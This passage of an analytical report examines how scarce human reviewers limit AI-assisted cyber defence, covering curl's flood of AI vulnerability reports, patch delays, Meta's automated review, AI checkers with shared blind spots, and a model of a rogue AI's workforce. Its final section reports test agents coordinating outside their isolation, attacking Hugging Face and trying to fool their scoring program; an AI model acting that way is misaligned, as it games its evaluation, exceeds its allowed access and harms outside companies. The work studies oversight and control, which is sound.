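By spring the poor reports had largely disappeared, but curl's maintainers had more work. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes Stenberg as saying that good reports were arriving more often than ever and putting the team under serious load. Maintainers of other projects had the same experience. IlSoftware.it's *Non ce la facciamo più* puts curl's report volume in May at about double the 2025 level and four to five times the 2024 level. More accurate AI added to the maintainers' work, at least at first, because they could no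 longer dismiss most of the reports.

Curl then narrowed its private reporting channel. Since 26 October it has accepted only vulnerabilities rated high or critical there, and people must report less severe ones in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, wrote that the key maintainers were overloaded. He conceded that each report would take as much work as before, but hoped more people would share it. However, attackers can now read about the less severe flaws before curl has fixed them.

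Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends AI findings to maintainers who ask for them, before any human has reviewed the findings. According to Help Net Security, the service is meant for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It shortens Anthropic's own review queue because the maintainers check the findings instead.

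Curl joined, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, about three months' worth at its 2025 rate. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the team judged that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability described in the report.

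Before the launch, professional testers had checked 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner and rejected only one. Curl accepted a much smaller share of its 45 findings, but the testers could still have been right. Anthropic had rated 44 of curl's findings as low severity, and curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. The testers could also confirm that a bug was real without determining whether it endangered curl's users. Outsiders can do some of the work of confirming a flaw, but a project can't easily delegate the final judgement.

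### Accepting and installing the fix

Maintainers have to approve a patch because they will be responsible for the code afterwards. According to Anthropic, high and critical flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At the time, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The average leaves out the flaws still waiting for a patch, so the typical time was probably longer.

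AI can draft the fix. Stenberg found that some patches in the OSS Scanner reports were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through a long report and write the fix by hand. Thirteen days after the email arrived, the curl team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems in it. That is quick for a small team, but Stenberg said curl might leave the programme if the findings stayed so trivial.

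Organisations that own their code and employ people to maintain it have moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. In three weeks, companies using Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Anthropic says they were faster because they did not have to work through volunteer maintainers and a formal disclosure process. The flaws may also have been easier to fix, so the comparison cannot show how much delay those two things cause.

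The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, shows how work can pile up at this step. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes scanning 230 code repositories in three days in August 2026. Critical findings came with a draft patch that had already been reviewed separately, but a committee for each project still assesses its findings and fixes them on its own schedule. Under a scanning offer that TNW (2026) described in August, a person also has to approve every patch before anyone uses it.

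A software patch protects users only once they install it. Gunnar Hellekson, a Red Hat executive, estimated in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical vulnerability. Red Hat sells help with this problem, but his estimate is close to a figure from the telecoms company Verizon. Its 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of exploited flaws in internet-facing equipment over the year, and took a median of 32 days.

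An organisation's IT staff decide when to install a patch, and they have good reasons to wait. A patch can break other software or require a restart, and the CrowdStrike outage showed how much damage an untested update can do. There is little sign that AI has shortened the wait. In May, Anthropic reported that companies such as Palo Alto Networks were releasing many more patches than usual, which gives customers more to test.

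### The vulnerability database backlog

IT staff have to choose which patches to install first, and many rely on the US National Vulnerability Database to decide. Analysts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) add details to newly published vulnerabilities, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Without those details, automatic scanners may not detect that a company has the vulnerable software.

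NIST fell behind in analysing entries in its vulnerability database before AI-written reports became a serious burden. In February 2024 it sharply cut back its analysis, citing the growing number of vulnerabilities and a change in support from other government agencies. By March 2025 it had returned to its earlier pace, but new entries had risen 32% in 2024, so the backlog was still growing.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every software flaw. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and flaws in software that is used by the federal government or is otherwise critical. Curl made a similar choice in October, when it reserved its private channel for the most serious reports.

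Publication of vulnerabilities has continued to accelerate. VulnCheck counted 93,450 published by early November 2026, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. Only about 0.5% came from Anthropic's work. Many people now use AI to look for flaws, so human review would remain a limit even if Anthropic stopped scanning.

### Isolating machines and seizing servers

Patching usually takes weeks, but a defender facing an active intruder may have only minutes. By CrowdStrike's measure, criminals took an average of 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first machine they entered to another on the same network.

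To stop attackers, a security analyst on shift can disconnect the infected machine, often after asking the people who depend on it. This causes little disruption if the machine is an office laptop, but disconnecting a hospital's records server could harm patients. Published response times usually include both the investigation and this decision, so it is hard to say how long the decision itself takes.

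The earlier queue example suggests how much a shortage of analysts could delay a response. If analysts were busy 90% of the time, requests would wait an average of 27 minutes before anyone looked at them, which is nearly all of the intruder's 29 minutes. Automation has helped most at this step, because products such as Microsoft Defender can isolate a machine without waiting if the owner has approved such responses in advance.

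Seizing an attacker's servers is slower, since it usually takes a court order or the cooperation of the company that hosts them. On 13 May 2025 Microsoft filed a lawsuit over Lumma, a program that criminals used to steal passwords. On 21 May it announced that it and its partners had seized or blocked about 2,300 internet domains. Eight days is fast for a court process, but it doesn't include the investigation that came before. AI might speed up tracing the servers and writing up the evidence, but a judge still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

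### How many qualified reviewers there are

ISC2, a professional body for security staff, estimated in 2024 that about 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide. If all of them worked in shifts and only reviewed AI workers, about 1.3 million would be on duty at any moment. If each could direct 14 AI workers, together they could direct about 18 million, roughly half of Li and Bye's lowest estimate of how many agents the world's AI hardware could run.

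The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a narrower category, information security analysts, and counted about 183,000 of them in 2024. By the same calculation, they could direct about 610,000 AI workers, fewer than the million in the running example.

Even these figures greatly overstate review capacity. Many people in cybersecurity write policies, check compliance, train staff or manage passwords. A US government framework divides the field into more than 40 work roles. If the world's 5.5 million cybersecurity workers were spread evenly over 40 roles, each role would have about 140,000 people. The real distribution is uneven, but the calculation shows how much specialisation reduces the supply of people for any one role.

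To approve a change to a system, a person must know that particular system and have permission to alter it. The 140,000 people in one role work for thousands of employers, and hardly any of them could approve a change to a particular bank's payment system. In 2025, the group that decided on a vulnerability in curl had seven people. TechTarget points out that some open-source projects that large companies depend on have only a handful of unpaid maintainers, or none.

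Training a reviewer takes years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says information security analysts typically need a bachelor's degree and some experience in a related job. ISC2's best-known certificate, the CISSP, requires five years of paid experience, though a relevant degree can replace one of them. A student starting university would need about eight years to qualify. An experienced engineer can learn a new employer's systems much sooner, perhaps in months, but employers can only hire such people from one another.

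The supply of analysts also grows slowly. The bureau projects that the number of US analysts will rise by 29% between 2024 and 2034, or about 2.6% a year. By comparison, Li estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year.

Adding reviewers in a hurry can let in an attacker. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a small file-compression program included in many Linux systems. Its main maintainer was overworked, and other accounts were pressing him to accept help. He eventually let Jia Tan publish releases. In early 2024 Jia Tan used that access to add a back door, which a Microsoft engineer discovered by chance a few weeks later.

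To add capacity, Red Hat and IBM have announced Project Lightwell, a plan for 20,000 engineers to find vulnerabilities and supply tested patches. If each of Anthropic's 31,590 unreviewed candidates took two working days to check, 20,000 engineers could clear the list in just over three working days. But they could not accept patches on behalf of curl or any other project that had not given them permission. They could distribute their own patched copies to customers without waiting for the maintainers, but everyone else would still have to wait.

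### Which delays more reviewers would shorten

Scarce reviewers are only one of the things that slow cyber defence. The table separates them from the other main causes.

| Decision | Main causes of delay | Would more reviewers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming a flaw | Too few people who can judge it | Yes |
| Telling the maintainers | Maintainers already have too many reports | Yes, if they know the project |
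| Accepting a fix | Too few maintainers, testing, release dates | Partly |
| Installing a fix | Testing, downtime, customers who do not update | A little |
| Isolating a machine | Busy analysts, fear of disrupting work | Yes, at busy times |
| Seizing servers | Gathering evidence, court process | Hardly |

Release dates can delay a fix even after review is finished. Curl's team had confirmed the one real vulnerability from its Mythos scan by 11 May, but planned to publish it with the next release in late June. More reviewers would not have brought that date forward. Customers can also be slow to install a fix. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England, spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

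As a rough example, suppose a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch and a large company then takes 40 days to install the patch, leaving it exposed for 54 days. If many extra reviewers cut the two weeks to two days, the company would still be exposed for 42 days, only 22% less. Faster testing and installation could save it more time than any number of reviewers.

That calculation applies only to flaws that somebody has started to process. The 31,590 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed could wait indefinitely, and more reviewers could make a much larger difference there. How much safer this would make anyone depends on how dangerous those candidates are. Only two of the 442 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic are known to have been used in attacks. That is only mildly reassuring, since attackers try to avoid notice and many of those flaws now have patches. But 36 of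 the 45 candidates that curl received were ordinary bugs. If most of the remaining candidates are as minor, the reviewers' most valuable work would be finding the few dangerous ones, and leaving most of the rest unfixed would do little harm.

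## Ways to let each reviewer direct more AI workers

Reviewers who concentrate on the few dangerous requests can support more AI workers than reviewers who take requests in the order they arrive. An organisation can raise k = u/(at) by sending fewer of each worker's actions to a human, which lowers the request rate *a*, or by making each request easier to judge, which lowers the review time *t*. It can also put more reviewers on duty (*H*). Most of these methods let some harmful actions through, so *k* alone doesn't show how well a method works.

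### Ranking requests by risk

Suppose that reviewers have time for only some of the requests. A request has a chance *p* of being harmful, and would then cause a loss *L*. If the reviewer stops a share *d* of such requests, reviewing one prevents an expected loss of p d L. Dividing by the review time gives the harm prevented per minute:

priority = p d L / t

Reviewing the highest-priority requests first prevents the most harm in the time available, because a minute spent on a higher-ranked request always prevents more harm than a minute spent on a lower-ranked one. The inputs in this table are illustrative.

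| Request | Chance of harm | Catch rate | Loss | Review time | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to power-station controls | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | $10 million | 1 hour | $150 |
| Firewall change | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | $200,000 | 4 minutes | $40 |
| Password reset | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $10,000 | 20 seconds | $1.50 |
| Very large code change | 1 in 100 | 10% | $100,000 | 2 hours | $0.83 |

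The large code change is the most likely to be harmful, but it comes last because a reviewer would spend two hours on it and probably miss the problem. It needs some other check, or its author should split it into parts that a person can follow.

Sorting raises *k* only if the lowest-ranked requests can go ahead without a reviewer. The ranking doesn't make it safe to release a high-risk request that nobody had time to read. The ranking also depends on estimates of *p* and *L* that somebody has to make before the review, and a dangerous request with a low score may never reach a human.

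Open-source projects already seem to use risk to decide which AI-written changes to review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), in projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of AI agents' tests, 41% of their refactorings (rewrites meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged) and 25% of their bug fixes went unreviewed. For human-written changes, the unreviewed share ranged only from 8% to 14% across types of change.

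People who run fleets of agents may simply be reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of open-source AI research code, found that the share of changes formally reviewed by another person fell below 30% for these people but stayed at about 80% for changes with no sign of AI use.

### How Meta sorts its code changes

The most detailed account of sorting by risk comes from Meta, where the number of code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share reviewed within a day fell. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the company's response, a system called RADAR that merges low-risk changes without waiting for a human. An AI-written change goes through these steps:

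1. **Source.** RADAR identifies what produced the change. Many come from runbooks, which are stored prompts for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code.
2. **Track record.** A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents in the live service over the past 60 days, and if people rarely rejected or reverted them. It must also have produced enough changes to judge. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents.
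3. **Exclusions.** Open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting rules and anything that needs an extra review go to a human.
4. **Risk score.** A statistical model ranks changes by how likely they are to cause an incident. Runbooks with strong records can use RADAR for the safest 50% of changes, and other AI sources for the safest 20%.
5. **AI review.** A language model reads the change. It approves only if every part falls into a category that Meta considers safe, such as added tests or comments, and if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
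6. **Tests and delay.** The change must pass automatic tests. It then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

A change that fails any step goes to a human reviewer. Each runbook is limited to between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, which restricts the damage a bad runbook can do before somebody notices. Changes written by people can follow a similar route, but by default only the safest 5% qualify.

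RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate.

Those rates are not directly comparable, because RADAR picks the changes least likely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues illustrate their risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, so a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. This gap comes from the changes themselves, and RADAR selects much more strictly, so selection might explain most of the fiftyfold difference.

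The rates also include every change RADAR reviewed, even the 38% it didn't merge. If all the incidents came from the merged changes, their incident rate would be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes.

A fair test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results. Meta has not reported such a test, but it relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues saw no sign that reverts or incidents increased afterwards. Loosening the rules gradually is a sensible way to lower *a*, as long as the organisation would notice if the fault rate rose.

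### Checking a random sample

Random checks are the simplest way to notice faulty actions. If a share *q* of actions is faulty and a reviewer examines *n* actions chosen at random, the chance of finding no fault is (1 − q)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, the reviewer must examine about 3/q actions, or about 3/(dq) if they recognise only a share *d* of the faults.

| Share of actions that are faulty | Checks needed by a perfect reviewer | Checks needed by a reviewer who catches half |
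|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

The number of checks needed to detect a given fault rate does not depend on how many actions there are. If all million AI workers in the running example were active, they would take a million actions an hour. About 214 reviewers, each making 14 checks an hour, could examine 3,000 of those actions in an hour and would probably find at least one fault if one action in 1,000 were faulty.

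But they would find only about three of that hour's 1,000 harmful actions, usually after those actions had taken effect. Sampling helps managers discover that a category they had treated as safe is not, but it does little to prevent a single rare action that could cause a disaster.

By the same arithmetic, a runbook with 600 incident-free changes could still cause an incident once in every 200 changes. Past behaviour is also better evidence about honest mistakes than about whether an AI system will act against its operators, because such a system may behave differently when the stakes are higher.

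### Deciding once for many actions

A human can approve a whole class of actions in advance. Some of Meta's changes come from fixed scripts that make the same edit in thousands of places, and a person approves the script instead of each edit. Meta does not do this for scripts that use a language model, because their output varies from one place to the next. Anthropic's Claude Code similarly needs no permission to use tools that can only read or search files.

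Pre-approval lowers *a* and removes the wait, so it suits urgent responses such as isolating an infected laptop. Pre-approval fails when the rule covers more than its author realised. By June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking, and Anthropic found that many of these rules allowed practically any command. A pre-approved response can also repeat an error many times. If a harmless update looked like an infection, a rule for isolating machines could disconnect a whole hospital. A cap on how often the rule can act would bring in a human before that happened.

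Making actions reversible lowers *L*, so fewer of them are worth reviewing. Suppose that one request in 1,000 wrongly disconnects a laptop, which costs $100 before someone reconnects it. A three-minute review at $60 an hour costs $3 and, if it catches 90% of such mistakes, prevents an average of nine cents of loss per request. If the mistake instead caused a permanent loss of $100,000, the same review would prevent an average of $90.

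Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check, lets the agent edit files inside a project freely because version control keeps the old copies. However, reverting a change helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and it can't undo a data leak. Meta also lets some human-written changes take effect before a colleague reviews them. This removes the wait but saves no reviewer time unless Meta later drops the review.

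Reviewers can also approve a plan and leave the steps to the AI worker. If a plan covers eight hours of work and takes 12 minutes to review, *k* is 0.7 / (0.125 × 0.2) = 28, double the figure in the running example. Reviewers may check plans more carefully than individual steps, as Claude Code's users seem to do.

A plan does not protect anyone if it is vague or the worker departs from it. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automatic check had missed. In most cases, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A useful plan therefore states what the worker may not do, and separate software enforces those limits.

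### Evidence, tests and proofs

Reviewers spend less time on a request when it comes with evidence they can check quickly. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on software patches that looked right but were wrong. Of 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a reproduction, such as an input and the output it produced. A human could rerun most of these quickly.

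Rejections are easier to check than approvals because one failing input shows that a patch is wrong, while showing that it is right takes more than one passing input. Unfortunately, the damage comes from wrongly approved patches.

Smaller requests also take less time to review. Pomona, a Bloomberg tool that proposes small improvements to code, opened 39 pull requests in an early trial. According to *Pomona* (2026), the team accepted 32, of which 28 needed no further work and 25 drew no comment beyond the required approval. The trial was tiny, and requests may have been approved without comment because the changes were easy to review or because the reviewers were careless. Splitting work up also raises *a*, so it increases *k* only if the parts take less time in total to review than the whole.

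Automatic tests can take over much of the checking, as they did in the rewrite of Bun, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to test. To cover every case, engineers can write a precise specification of what the program must do and give a formal mathematical proof that the code meets it. A small, well-tested program can check the proof, so the reviewer needs to read only the specification.

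The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers in Australia proved correct in 2009. The code was about 8,700 lines long, and the proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of general tools. If AI workers could write such proofs cheaply, review time would depend on the length of the specification and hardly at all on the length of the code. But a proof only shows that the code meets its specification, for example that a program never reads another customer's file. It cannot show that the specification is right, or settle questions of judgment such as whether disconnecting a particular hospital is wise.

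### Tiers of reviewers and training

Tiered review saves the time of the scarcest experts. Suppose a specialist reviews every request and spends five minutes on each. If each AI worker makes one request per hour, the specialist can direct about eight workers. If less experienced reviewers settle 80% of requests and pass on the hardest 20%, which take the specialist ten minutes each, the specialist can support 21 workers. The organisation then needs one and a half first-tier reviewers for each specialist, but those reviewers are easier to find.

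This assumes that the first tier can identify the requests it cannot assess reliably. Anthropic's automatic check has two tiers, both AI. In tests, the first tier, a fast filter, missed 6.6% of dangerous actions in a small set from real use and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower check of the actions the filter had flagged cut the unnecessary blocks to 0.4%, but it raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%, because the slower check cleared some that the filter had correctly flagged.

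Training more reviewers raises *H* without lowering the catch rate, but capacity grows only in proportion to the number of reviewers. If compute and the rogue AI both grew 4.6-fold in a year, the running example would need 46,000 reviewers on duty instead of 10,000 just to keep its 7 to 1 advantage. Qualifying people to review only a narrow range of requests would help sooner, because someone can learn to judge password resets much faster than power-station controls. Practice on known bad requests could also raise the catch rate.

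Automating the easy reviews may make it harder to train beginners, because programmers learn a system partly by reviewing each other's changes. Adams and colleagues think the benefits outweigh this drawback at Meta for now, but say that may change as automation spreads.

### AI reviewers

If AI systems could approve requests on their own, organisations could use spare compute for review as well as for labour. Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that software development has already reached that point.

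Programmers review code to find defects, keep a consistent style, spread knowledge and stay aware of changes. Monperrus thinks AI agents can serve all four purposes more cheaply. An agent can read the whole project and its history, run the tests and fix what it finds at any hour. He also argues that requiring humans to review AI-written code is a dead end, because the code looks plausible and careful reading takes too long, so people approve it out of habit while the queue grows. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code that a named person must answer for.

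Monperrus's criticism of human review fits the experiment in which testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. His case for AI reviewers is weaker, because the paper contains no new data and much of the evidence it cites measures how well agents write code, not how rarely they approve something harmful. He accepts that AI reviewers can miss defects silently and that hostile submissions can mislead them. But he also cites research suggesting that human reviewers seldom catch deep faults, so AI reviewers may not have to be very good to match them.

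The largest study so far of the shift to AI code review found that decisions became faster but reviews did not improve. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) followed 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects from May 2022 to February 2026. It compared three periods in each project, which were before the project used generative AI for review, after it adopted language models that only comment, and after it adopted agents that can also run tools and look through the project.

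In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, the time to a decision fell by 2.5 days per 1,000 lines of code, from 8.5 days, once agents arrived. In projects that moved quickly to agents, it fell by 4.5 days, from 10.4. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on the earlier language models.

To judge review quality, Zhong and colleagues counted "review smells", warning signs such as very large changes or missing explanations. In the two periods with AI reviewers, 69–76% of pull requests reviewed only by humans had at least one smell, compared with 78–94% of those that involved an AI reviewer or other automated tool. The difference came mainly from one smell, which appears when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. A company that sends every change to one AI reviewer triggers it automatically, so the difference does not show that AI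 made review worse. The study did not count the defects that reviewers missed, and its results are associations that may have other causes.

It found that when an agent started a review or several agents took part, agents did the inspection in 75–95% of cases, and a person then added one short comment. In one case the person could not reproduce the bug but thought the fix looked reasonable, and the project merged it. The person's *t* had fallen because they were relying on the agent's reading. The company that He and colleagues studied went further and approved some changes automatically after an AI review.

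AI checks can also lower *a*. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with Anthropic's automatic check than under the previous default. If that cut the request rate in the running example to a ninth, *k* would rise from 14 to 126, enough for the reviewers to direct all million workers. But the remaining requests would probably be the difficult ones, and if each took 12 minutes, *k* would be about 31.

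These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and the company does not recommend the check as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. One engineer Vorwerck interviewed still verifies each action by hand when Claude Code works on his company's live systems.

### When checkers share blind spots

To reduce missed defects, Monperrus proposes requiring several AI reviewers to agree before a change goes ahead. This helps more if the reviewers miss different defects.

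Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and that either can block one. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. In general, if each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

both miss = m² + ρ m(1 − m)

A correlation of 0 means that one checker's misses don't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that both miss the same requests. The table applies the formula to the 140 harmful requests an hour in the running example, of which one checker alone would let 14 through.

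| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | Harmful requests approved per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 3.9 |
| 0.56 | 6% | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10% | 14 |

The 0.56 correlation comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had AI judges choose the better of two answers and compared their mistakes. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, a second checker stops only about four in ten of the harmful requests the first one missed, instead of the nine in ten it would stop if their mistakes were independent.

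Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. With an average correlation ρ, *n* judges provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) judges whose errors are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues also made ten judges out of five smaller models by giving each model two kinds of prompt. The ten judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were equivalent to about 1.4.

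Judging answers differs from approving actions, but other tasks give similar results. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for the same problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of three programs gave 43% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups of five gave 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figure fell below 30%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made errors in the same places, so passing cases from one to the other gained little.

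Having a model review its own work is convenient, but the model still misses many errors. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers used a logic solver to prove that 89 pieces of AI-written code had security flaws, then asked each model to review the code it had written. The models missed 21.3% of the flaws.

A different model can help catch errors that the model that wrote the work misses, though the evidence is thin. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs. Two reviews by the model that wrote them found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, which may have been the stronger reviewer. Song also had doubts about some of the records and excluded one set.

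A weaker checker may be worth adding if it makes different mistakes from the stronger one. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models were wrong about 11% of the time and small ones about 34%. The reported correlations imply that two leading models would both be wrong on about 5.5% of cases, while a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8%. But the small model would also wrongly object to many good requests, and someone would have to deal with those objections.

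Human checkers are not fully independent either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programs that people had written separately failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check let through 116 of the dangerous commands. The human testers caught six of those, but would have caught about 16 if their decisions had been independent of the check's.

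Shared blind spots are even more serious when an organisation doubts its AI's aims. A reviewer built on the same model as the worker may share those aims, in which case its approval gives no protection. Until there is a reliable test for shared aims, the organisation can at least use known harmful requests to measure how often two checkers fail together on the kinds of harm it knows how to imitate.

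### The running example with these methods

In the running example, 10,000 reviewers can each direct 14 AI workers. Suppose the reviewers now see only the tenth of requests with the highest risk scores, so *a* falls from 1 to 0.1 per hour. Risky requests are harder, so *t* rises from three minutes to 12. Each reviewer can then direct 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 35 workers.

Suppose, as in Meta's illustration, that the riskiest tenth of requests contains 60% of the harmful ones. Suppose also that reviewers catch 90% of the harmful requests they see, and that one request in 1,000 is harmful. The table also covers the case where an AI checks everything the humans don't, and the earlier example of approving plans.

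| Method | AI workers per reviewer | AI workers in use | Effective advantage | Harmful requests approved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans review everything | 14 | 140,000 | 7 to 1 | 14 |
| Humans approve eight-hour plans | 28 | 280,000 | 14 to 1 | Depends on whether workers keep to the plan |
| Humans review the riskiest tenth | 35 | 350,000 | 17.5 to 1 | 161 |
| The same, with an AI check that catches 89% of the rest | 35 | 350,000 | 17.5 to 1 | 36 |
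| The same, with an AI check that catches 50% of the rest | 35 | 350,000 | 17.5 to 1 | 91 |

Sorting alone lets through more than ten times as many harmful requests, nearly all of which the risk score had wrongly rated safe. With the better AI check, the number of harmful requests let through per AI worker returns to about what it was when humans reviewed everything, and two and a half times as many workers are in use. The 89% is the catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, in which the commands were clearly dangerous. The weaker check may be more realistic for requests that a risk score has already wrongly rated safe.

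An organisation could combine these methods, but it should not estimate the total gain by multiplying the separate gains, because plans, risk scores and AI checks all tend to remove the same easy requests. If the organisation used all one million AI workers and each review took 12 minutes, the 10,000 reviewers could look at only one request in 29.

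## Whether a rogue AI is free of the same limit

A rogue AI does not have to wait for a human reviewer, so the effective advantage has so far been calculated as if all of its workers were useful. But some of their labour would probably go to waste. The copies have to divide up the work and check each other's results, and nobody outside the group corrects a mistake they all share. They may also have to hide, run on computers that somebody could switch off at any moment, and guard against copies or successors with different aims.

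### Counting only useful rogue labour

If *s* is the share of the rogue AI's labour that is useful, the effective advantage becomes:

effective advantage = min(N, kH) / (sR)

In the running example, reviewers can direct 140,000 AI workers and the rogue AI runs 20,000, so legitimate actors have a 7 to 1 advantage. If half of the rogue AI's labour is wasted, it has the equivalent of 10,000 workers and the advantage doubles to 14 to 1.

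| Useful share of rogue labour | Useful rogue workers | Effective advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20,000 | 7 to 1 |
| 75% | 15,000 | 9.3 to 1 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 14 to 1 |
| 25% | 5,000 | 28 to 1 |
| 14% | 2,800 | 50 to 1 |

Several modest losses can together use up about half of a rogue AI's labour. Suppose coordination and checking take 20% of the labour, mistakes ruin 15% of what is left, hiding takes 10% of what is left after that, and lost computers take 20% of the rest. The useful share is then 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 49%.

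Legitimate actors' AI workers also make mistakes and get in each other's way. If both sides waste half their labour, the advantage returns to 7 to 1. Legitimate actors benefit only if the rogue AI wastes a larger share of its labour than they do, and the most likely causes of that extra waste are having to hide and losing computers.

A rogue AI can also make up for waste by running more workers, while legitimate actors who have run out of reviewers cannot. If its workforce grows 4.6-fold a year, as in the earlier example, it reaches parity after about 15 months. If half its labour is useless, its workforce must double once more, which delays parity to about 21 months.

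### Which costs grow with the number of workers

Coordination gets harder as a group grows, but its share of the labour need not rise much. A group of 20,000 workers contains almost 200 million pairs, so the workers can't all consult each other. If each coordinator looks after ten workers, and each higher coordinator looks after ten coordinators, 20,000 workers need about 2,200 coordinators. The overhead stays near 10% for a group of any size, although instructions pass through more layers in a larger one.

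Duplicated effort is likely to take a growing share of a group's work as the group grows, because more workers will try the same idea before they hear that someone else has. A mistake in a shared tool also wastes more labour when more workers rely on it. Unreliable computers, by contrast, should waste about the same share of work in a group of 100 as in a group of 20,000.

The risk of conflicting aims depends more on how a rogue AI's copies differ than on how many there are. Identical copies start with the same dispositions, though different tasks and experiences could make those dispositions diverge. If a rogue AI trains a more capable successor, it has to make the new system pursue the aims it intends, a problem its own developers failed to solve. It could avoid that problem by only copying itself, but it would then fall behind developers who keep improving their systems.

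### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were test agents from OpenAI, a legitimate developer, and ran on its computers. From 7 July OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents apart from each other. To measure their full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products.

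Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of how the agents worked together, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had turned an internal software service into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

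Most of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. The agents looked for a way to fool the program that would score them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

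### How well the agents coordinated

The agents organised themselves quickly. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent with a large budget became the main organiser and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this organiser. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

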